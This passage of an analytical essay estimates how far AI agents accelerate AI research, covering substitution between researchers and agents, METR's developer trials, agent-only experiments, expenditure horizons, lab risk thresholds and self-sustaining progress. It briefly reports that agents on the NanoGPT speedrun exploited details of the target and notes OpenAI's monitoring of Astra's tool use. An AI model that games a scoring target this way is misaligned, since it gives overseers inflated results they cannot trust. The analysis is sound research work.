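while the gain from doubling both is x^(1/ρ), or 2. The extra term inside the brackets is always positive. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the extra term raises the product above 2. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the same term lowers it. The rule also works for increases other than doubling, even if people and AI labor grow by different factors.

Diminishing returns to total effort don't change which is larger, the product of the separate gains or the gain from doubling both inputs. Suppose research progress equals effort to the power λ, perhaps because ideas get harder to find or because teams duplicate work. Every gain is then raised to the power λ, which preserves their order. With a λ of 0.5 and a σ of 2, each separate gain is 1.207, their product is 1.457, and doubling both gives 1.414. An analyst who assumed that doubling both inputs would double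 progress would compare 1.457 with 2 and wrongly conclude that the inputs were complements, so the experiment needs a group that gets more of both. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the same property when they assume constant returns in their index of research effort and use a separate elasticity to capture how effort turns into progress.

The rule can fail if returns diminish more sharply than a power function allows. Suppose σ between people and AI labor is 1, but cognitive labor and experimental compute have an elasticity of 0.5, equal weights and a fixed supply of chips. Doubling either people or AI labor alone then multiplies output by 1.17. The product of those two effects is 1.37, but doubling both multiplies output by only 1.33. People and AI labor would be wrongly classified as substitutes, because the fixed supply of chips limits output most when both are doubled. A score with a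 maximum, such as the percentage of a benchmark solved, has the same effect.

### How many teams it takes

Doubling an input is easy to explain but produces small differences. Suppose the logarithm of team output has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a team one standard deviation above the typical team produces about 1.65 times as much. The table shows roughly how many teams each of the four groups needs for the difference to be twice its standard error, assuming equal weights and constant returns.

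| Increase | σ | Product of separate gains | Gain from both together | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs twofold | 0.5 | 1.78 | 2 | 290 |
| Both inputs twofold | 2 | 2.12 | 2 | 1,120 |
| People twofold, AI labor tenfold | 0.5 | 2.42 | 3.33 | 40 |
| People twofold, AI labor tenfold | 2 | 6.31 | 5.24 | 115 |
| Both inputs tenfold | 0.5 | 3.31 | 10 | 4 |
| Both inputs tenfold | 2 | 18.8 | 10 | 10 |

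No lab has a thousand comparable teams, and none can give a team ten times as many researchers for a month. The middle rows are more realistic, especially if teams switch between allotments so the lab can compare each team with itself. If comparing teams with themselves halves the standard deviation, the lab needs a quarter as many teams.

An experiment that changes only AI labor needs far fewer teams. To distinguish the 73% gain from the 21% gain, a lab would need about 16 teams with eight times their usual AI labor and 16 with their usual amount. Both predictions depend on the lab's cost shares, though, so errors in its accounts would affect them. For teams of ten that use agents at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher in October, an eightfold increase for 20 working days would cost about $54 million at list prices. That is a lot for one experiment, but only about 0.1% of the $50 billion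 that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

### Asking managers instead

The cheapest option in Cunningham and colleagues' ranking is the manager survey described earlier. Its questions can also cover people and agents if "twice the compute" is changed to "twice the AI labor." Once managers have given all three answers, the doubling rule applies directly.

Rounding can change the result. If a manager answers 1.4, 1.4 and 2, the answers imply complements, because 2 is more than 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. If the last answer is 1.9, they imply substitutes. Many people would probably say without thinking that doubling everything doubles progress, which would bias the result toward complements wherever returns diminish.

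A manager survey could help a lab choose which teams to include in a real experiment, although staff surveys of uplift already show how badly people can answer hypothetical questions about their own work. If answers from managers of infrastructure teams imply that AI substitutes for researchers, and answers from managers of teams exploring new methods imply that it complements them, the lab should test those groups separately.

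### People, agents and mixed teams

Another design compares people without AI, agents without people, and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Chan and colleagues include this comparison among their metrics and ask that mixed teams follow a set protocol. The protocol might let people review the agents' output, redirect their approach or take over part of a task.

This design would distinguish the two hypothetical labs from the previous section:

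| Team | Output if agents need direction | Output if agents work independently |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people without AI | 100 | 100 |
| Agents without people | 0 | 183 |
| 100 people with agents | 283 | 283 |

The mixed team does best in both labs because it has more resources. Chan and colleagues are right that people still contribute something when the mixed team does best, but that alone doesn't make people and agents complements. When agents work independently, the mixed team's output is the sum of the other two teams' outputs. If returns to total effort are constant, output above that sum means people and agents raise each other's productivity.

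If people supervise agents only by reviewing their output, a win for the mixed team means the review improves the work. But the result is weak evidence about the value of review if people and agents do separate parts of a task.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of these experiments as moderate. Skilled researchers are expensive to recruit, although adding a team of agents costs little where a human baseline already exists. The result also depends on how experienced the human participants are, since agents that outperform new graduates may do worse than senior researchers. Agents have an advantage on well-defined tasks that can run in parallel, while long, ambiguous tasks favor mixed teams. A lab that tested only well-defined, parallel tasks could therefore make AI look much closer to replacing researchers than it is.

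Companies may be reluctant to publish either outcome. If mixed teams do much better than agents alone, the result could undermine the marketing of agents, and if agents do better alone, it could alarm the public about jobs and control. It would help if companies committed to publishing the results before the experiment starts.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known randomized trial of AI in software work, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), varied people's access to AI but not the number of people. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and nearly all of these were randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When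 AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, many of them specific to experienced people working on large projects with high standards. They warned against applying the result to other settings or future models. The tools are now long out of date, so the trial is useful mainly for what it teaches about method.

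Developers defined each task before learning whether they could use AI, so AI could not inflate the result by producing wordier code or splitting the work into more pieces. But the trial measured speed, not the value of everything a developer does. It also did not vary the number of people, so it can't be used to estimate σ. Speed alone is not enough to infer σ, because agents can slow people down at first and still replace them later, or speed them up without being able to replace them.

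METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR had concluded that the results were unreliable and that it needed a new design. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that were assigned as "AI-disallowed." METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

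For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 4% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If the developer withholds those four from the trial, the measured saving is 4%, but the saving across all ten is 22%. This bias grows as AI improves, because more tasks become unpleasant to do without it.

Something similar had happened in the early-2025 trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended projects also stayed out of the study because they were hard to package as tasks, even though AI might have helped more with them.

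Agents made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to comply. It could also assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own but make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but would make refusals more common and the estimates less precise.

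An AI lab could avoid much of this trouble by leaving everyone's existing agents in place and randomly giving some teams more. Nobody would lose access, and researchers would have less reason to hide their best uses of AI. The lab could measure a month's results instead of hours per task, so it wouldn't matter how many agents ran at once. The lab could then estimate the value of additional AI labor, which it also needs to know when dividing its budget between agents and new hires.

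### Agents working alone

Experiments without people have produced the most striking results. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to get a fourfold speedup.

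Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much the starting code could be improved, and that real training runs would not become 52 times as fast. The comparison with a person is more informative, but it covers only one working day and doesn't measure how far the person would get in a month, or how much agents and people would achieve on the same budget. Still, the agent no longer needs a researcher's help with a short optimization task that has a clear score.

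Anthropic's other experiment involved a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using the 800 hours and $18,000 of compute mentioned earlier. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

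The agents had ten times as many working hours as the researchers, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. If each researcher is paid $2 million a year, as in the earlier examples, a week of the two researchers' time costs about $80,000, and the agents did better for less than a quarter of that. At $150 an hour, the researchers' week would cost $12,000, which is less than the agents cost. Neither figure includes the compute the researchers used.

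The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Such research is meant to find methods that work on the models a lab will release, and a method can score well on small models for reasons that don't apply to large ones. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it, so the "AI-only" team included some human labor, of the kind researchers say is hardest to hand over to AI.

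These results are good evidence that agents can take over designing, running and analyzing experiments when somebody supplies a well-defined goal. In the task model, they support a higher α, but they don't show whether agents can make up for a shortage of people who choose goals. A follow-up could have agents and researchers each pick a problem and a scoring method, run both sets of projects with the same agents and budget, and ask reviewers who don't know who chose each project to judge the results. If the projects that agents chose were equally valuable, people would be losing their remaining advantage in choosing goals.

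### Comparing what a dollar buys

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 to provide the missing budget comparison. For a given optimization problem, it is the amount of spending at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people below that amount and worse above it. Measuring it requires a curve showing how an agent's results improve with spending, including the cost of its experiments, and a similar curve for people.

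METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two prolific contributors and estimates by an AI judge suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

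Each agent then got up to $10,000 over five days to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the four other models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, but the contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of those gains were good enough to accept. Many changes were minor adjustments to settings, and some exploited details of the target. For comparison, METR estimated all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

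The horizon is sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost could well be above $2,500, since METR left out much of the thinking and background research behind each contribution. The agents probably cost more than they needed to, because 70% to 90% of their cost came from experiments, which ran on a generous supply of chips. METR doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the horizon much, since the agents mostly ran out of good ideas. Labs have released stronger models since July, so the dollar figures are more out of date than the method.

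A lab should start spending on people before its spending on agents reaches the horizon. Suppose spending $x on an agent yields an improvement of √(x/2,500)%, while people gain 1% for every $2,500. Both reach 1% at $2,500, so that is the horizon. But after the first $625, which buys 0.5%, each extra dollar achieves more when spent on people. People would have needed $1,250 for that first 0.5%, so the agent saves the lab $625, a quarter of the horizon. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it a better measure of economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

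This pattern resembles partial replacement. Agents make the improvements they can find on a small budget, and people look for the rest. If agents eventually outperformed people at every budget, the curves would never cross, and the lab would have no reason to pay people to work on that problem. It might still need them for research without a clear score, which this method can't measure.

METR compared agents with people but didn't measure teams of both. In the example, a lab with $10,000 would gain 2% from agents alone, 4% from people alone, and 4.25% from the best division of the money between them. This assumes that the agents don't use up ideas people would have found. If a mixed team gained 6% on the same budget, people and agents would be helping each other, not just dividing the work. A team could also do worse than people alone, as developers using AI did in METR's first trial. Cunningham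 and colleagues want labs to publish all three spending curves for real training problems.

### Accidental experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes a lab's resources without anyone planning an experiment. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 seem to be a weak example, because the total number of chips in the analyzed reinforcement learning workloads fell by only about 2%. The figures from OpenAI described earlier imply that Astra-class models went from about a quarter of those chips to about a tenth in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the chips that Astra lost.

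The restrictions show that a lab can quickly move compute from one model's training and experiments to another's, which is substitution between uses of the same input. This isn't evidence that AI labor can replace researchers, or that researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. The figures don't include hours of human work, and nothing suggests that OpenAI replaced chips with people.

The figures also don't show that research continued at the same pace, because a lab will use spare chips even for much less valuable work. If an hour of chip time on other models were worth half as much as an hour on Astra, moving 85 of every 100 chips to those models would recover 42.5% of the lost value.

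The timing makes the episode harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models for deployment, and says that the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra compute in these workloads went to testing the new safeguards, so the drop started from an unusual level.

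One part of the episode, OpenAI's decision to start monitoring all use of Astra with tools, comes closer to a useful experiment. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If this made researchers' agents 20% more expensive without changing what they could do, then under the earlier equations AI spending relative to human pay would rise 10% with a σ of 0.5 and fall 9% with a σ of 1.5. But the median researcher's spending on agents quadrupled between mid-August and October, which would hide an effect of that size.

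A disruption that affected some teams' agents but not others' would be more informative. The lab could compare how the two groups' output and working hours changed. If people in the affected teams took over the agents' tasks and output held up, those people would be substituting for the agents, at least for a while. If output fell sharply even though people worked on those tasks full-time, they could not easily replace the agents. Neither result would show whether agents could replace the people, since the disruption changed only the supply of AI labor.

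## Checking the result against the pace of AI progress

If AI agents add a lot to research, AI should be improving faster than the growth in researchers and experimental compute can explain. This check covers everything a lab does, including work that leaves no logs, and it doesn't rely on what staff believe about their own productivity. But an analyst has to know how fast the inputs are growing and how fast AI is improving, and public estimates of both are rough.

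### Growth accounting for research

Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experimental compute and AI labor into one index of research effort. If a lab minimizes its costs, each input's cost share equals its output elasticity, so effort grows at the cost-share-weighted average of the inputs' growth rates:

g_R = S_H·g_H + S_E·g_E + S_M·g_M

Here S is a cost share, g is a logarithmic growth rate, and H, E and M stand for human researchers, experimental compute and AI labor.

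Suppose that in one year a lab doubles its researchers, triples its experimental compute and increases its AI labor 100-fold. If the cost shares are 33%, 66% and 1%, the growth rate of effort is

0.33 × ln 2 + 0.66 × ln 3 + 0.01 × ln 100 = 1.00,

which means that effort grows 2.7-fold. AI labor accounts for about 5% of that growth. If the shares are 30%, 60% and 10%, effort grows 3.8-fold and AI labor accounts for 35% of the growth.

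The answer therefore depends on AI labor's share of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share. Anthropic's figure for one week in July allows a guess. If running the agents took 6% of R&D compute, and compute made up two thirds of research spending, AI labor's share was about 4%. A 100-fold increase in AI labor would then add about 20% to research effort.

AI labor's share can also change a lot during a 100-fold increase, and the formula strictly applies only to small changes. Economists usually handle this by averaging the shares at the start and end of the period. If it rose from 0.1% to 10% over the year, effort would grow a little over threefold.

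When research effort starts growing faster, progress speeds up by less at first. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much training compute to reach the same capabilities. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year. On that assumption, a lasting rise in the growth of effort eventually raises the growth of efficiency by the same proportion. In the first year, much of the progress comes from the effort already in place, and each discovery makes the next one harder. If doubling effort immediately doubles the rate of discovery, efficiency in the example would rise 2.9-fold in the first year with the 1% share and 3.3-fold with the 10% share.

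### How fast algorithms improve

An analyst would have to measure algorithmic progress to within about 10% to tell those two cases apart, but the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list differ by far more than that.

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold |
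| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI has improved and attributing to algorithms whatever extra training compute doesn't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. For example, suppose models improve in a year as much as they would have from 12 times as much training compute with no change in algorithms. If labs used four times as much compute, algorithms improved threefold, but if they used five times as much, only 2.4-fold. Labs have published little about training compute since 2024, so errors of this size are likely.

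The statistical assumptions matter even more. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of them could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, or from a few methods that help mainly at large scale.

Methods that work only at large scale can make growth in compute look like a series of discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until a lab has enough compute to use them. If the lab already has such algorithms, a fourfold increase in compute raises capabilities 16-fold. An analyst who divided 16 by four would report a fourfold improvement in algorithms, even though researchers had discovered nothing new.

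Because progress compounds, doubling its pace would turn a threefold yearly improvement into a ninefold one. The estimates for all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold per year, so even a large effect from AI could be indistinguishable from differences between methods. An analyst should therefore compare successive years using one method.

Even a clear acceleration may not come from AI labor. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Agents were doing little of the labs' research then, so a new training method alone can probably nearly double the pace.

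### From researcher uplift to overall speed-up

Kwa converts researcher uplift into an overall speed-up with Greenblatt's rough rule:

speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, the uplift of 2.83 that Kwa inferred from code output gives a speed-up of 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, as given earlier. The median answer in Anthropic's staff survey, an uplift of 4, would give a speed-up of 2.14. So whether Anthropic's pace had more than doubled by March depends on whether its staff overestimated their own productivity.

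The rule is also ambiguous about which kind of progress is speeding up. Kwa applies it to a lab's overall progress, while Tadepalli applies it to software progress, meaning better algorithms and methods. Models also improve because labs train them with more compute, and faster research doesn't directly speed up that part. If software accounts for half of overall progress, it has to advance three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If it accounts for two thirds, it has to advance two and a half times as fast. Under the same rule, those speedups require researcher uplifts of 7.4 and 5.3, respectively.

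Those figures are close to two others in Redwood Research's post on the staff survey. Greenblatt guesses there that doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5, and believes that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic's estimate in April was much higher. It said a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the survey was right. Greenblatt was very skeptical that speeding up labor that much would only double the pace of progress.

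The last column below assumes that the speed-up is always a fixed power of uplift.

| Source | Uplift needed to double the pace | Speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 1.77 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 5 | 1.57 |
| AI Futures Project model | 8 | 1.41 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40 | 1.22 |

Giving labor and compute equal weight, Cotra calculates that a software speed-up of two to three times requires an uplift of four to nine. She adds that the required uplift grows over time, because a lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. She thinks Anthropic would need an uplift of perhaps 10 after several months at double the pace. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, but these reports share the biases of other self-reports.

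### What the labs' thresholds measure

Anthropic's threshold is met if AI doubles the company's pace of progress, or if the company expects it to, compared with the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for AI that improves itself, both relative to 2024. A model reaches the lower one, "High," if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The upper one, "Critical," requires fully automated research, which could be shown by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months.

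OpenAI's lower threshold concerns help per researcher, so a shortage of compute doesn't affect it. If each researcher's assistant adds as much as one more researcher, labor doubles and Greenblatt's rule gives a speed-up of 1.46. Reaching the fivefold pace in the upper threshold would require multiplying labor by about 19 with compute unchanged. The same agents could therefore put a company past OpenAI's lower threshold, close to Anthropic's and far from OpenAI's upper one.

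OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for pace don't show whether people are still necessary. A lab could double its pace with agents that are useless without human direction. OpenAI's test of whether an agent is better than human scientists comes closer to measuring replacement, as does Anthropic's separate test of whether AI could replace its research staff at a competitive cost.

### Anthropic's changing assessment

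In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress and that AI mostly helped with engineering rather than research judgment. This assessment is hard to reconcile with a speed-up of 1.77, but it fits the lower figures in the table. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which conversion it used.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

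By August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

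The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the estimate was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

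### METR's measurement of the pace

METR's November assessment is the most direct check so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

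Other ways of analyzing the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The choice of starting date can change the answer as much as the choice of models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026. If the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth sped up 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it started with Opus 4.6, the next model, growth sped up 4.28-fold. The second estimate depends heavily on one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6. A single unusual release matters less over METR's longer period.

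The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest for AI to practice and improve on. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could speed up progress on these tasks without speeding up progress on less well-defined work. In that case, the index would overstate how much agents are helping to make AI better in general.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for this figure, so outsiders can't check it. If the guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

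Ruling out training compute leaves experimental compute as a possible cause. If a lab buys R&D compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues it should, an uplift of K comes with K times the compute. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

If researchers become twice as productive and have twice the compute, the pace of software progress doubles. Without the extra compute, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to achieve the same doubling. On a log scale, labor accounts for 55% of the doubling and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

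This division depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, reports that the calculation assumes each additional chip costs the same. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Chips were scarce in 2026, so AI's true share is probably between 44% and 80%.

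METR and Tadepalli could also both be right if they are answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, none of the acceleration would have happened without AI. But a regulator who wants to know what would happen if Anthropic couldn't buy more chips needs Tadepalli's division.

### Whether progress can sustain itself

Faster progress in one year doesn't guarantee further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's own improvement is enough to keep it going, with no growth in compute or human labor. Their condition is

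(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithms) > 1.

The first term is 1 if algorithms and research effort have both tripled yearly, and the third is estimated at about 6.5. The second term, the increase in research productivity from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

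To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift by the end. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, this implies that productivity rose by 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. Labor is also only part of research effort, and using Greenblatt's rule to convert the fourfold uplift to a speed-up of 2.14 would lower the figure to 5%.

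Two other choices could reverse the conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which each new model probably helped more than the last. If all the gains came from the second half of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the response is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

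This calculation doesn't require a value for σ, because it uses the measured effect of better models on productivity. But it can't predict how that effect will change. If people or experiments complement AI labor and become the bottleneck, further improvements in AI will raise productivity less and less.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to calculate the response from AI labor's cost share. The estimates they cite imply that one point on the index is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labor. With a 4% cost share, this would raise research effort by about 1%. A 15% increase would require AI labor to make up at least half of research spending. The gap between 1% and 9% partly reflects inflated survey answers, but the cost-share method also misses the benefit of agents being able to do new tasks, because it treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one.

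Tadepalli's task model, with perfect substitution within automated tasks and complementarity between tasks, includes that benefit. In the model, progress becomes self-sustaining only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which means that each has a return above 1. The central estimate of the return is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. That share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

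The 49% figure does not account for any shortage of experimental compute. If the efficiency estimate reflects past growth in both labor and compute, and labor's exponent is 0.55, the return with compute fixed would be only 0.59. In their calibrations, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving research fast enough, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually lead to self-sustaining progress. So 9% against a threshold of 15% is compatible with roughly even odds of self-sustaining progress later.

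Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a more dramatic forecast in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by assuming that AI can do all research tasks. They cite central estimates of the return to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9. With a return above 1, progress speeds up, and they calculate that it would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appears. The estimates of the return come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, which may have made them too high.

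### Lags and the last human task

AI labor can take months to affect the pace of progress. Agents have to find improvements, and then the lab has to train a model that uses them, which can take three months or more. Labs can shorten the delay by training an existing model further. At OpenAI, total agent runtime did not exceed human working time until about June 2026. If Anthropic's use of agents grew on a similar schedule, much of the agents' work over the summer could not yet have affected the models METR assessed in October. Some of the acceleration since late 2025 would then need another explanation, and the full effect of this year's AI labor might not appear until 2027.

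The pace of progress can also hide how close agents are to replacing people. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Suppose that share reached 90%, the other 10% needed people, and research required all tasks in fixed proportions. A lab with 100 researchers could put them all on the remaining tasks and have the research capacity of 1,000 researchers working without AI. More agents would add nothing, but doubling the number of researchers would double capacity.

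If agents then learned the remaining tasks, and the lab had AI labor equivalent to 100,000 researchers, capacity would jump another 100-fold. With fixed experimental compute and an exponent of 0.55, software progress would become about 13 times as fast. Automating the final 10% of tasks would have a larger effect than automating the first 90%, and an analyst who extrapolated the earlier pace would miss this speedup.

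According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. People may still be necessary even if acceleration continues, because a lab can keep speeding up for some time by moving its researchers to the tasks that agents can't do.
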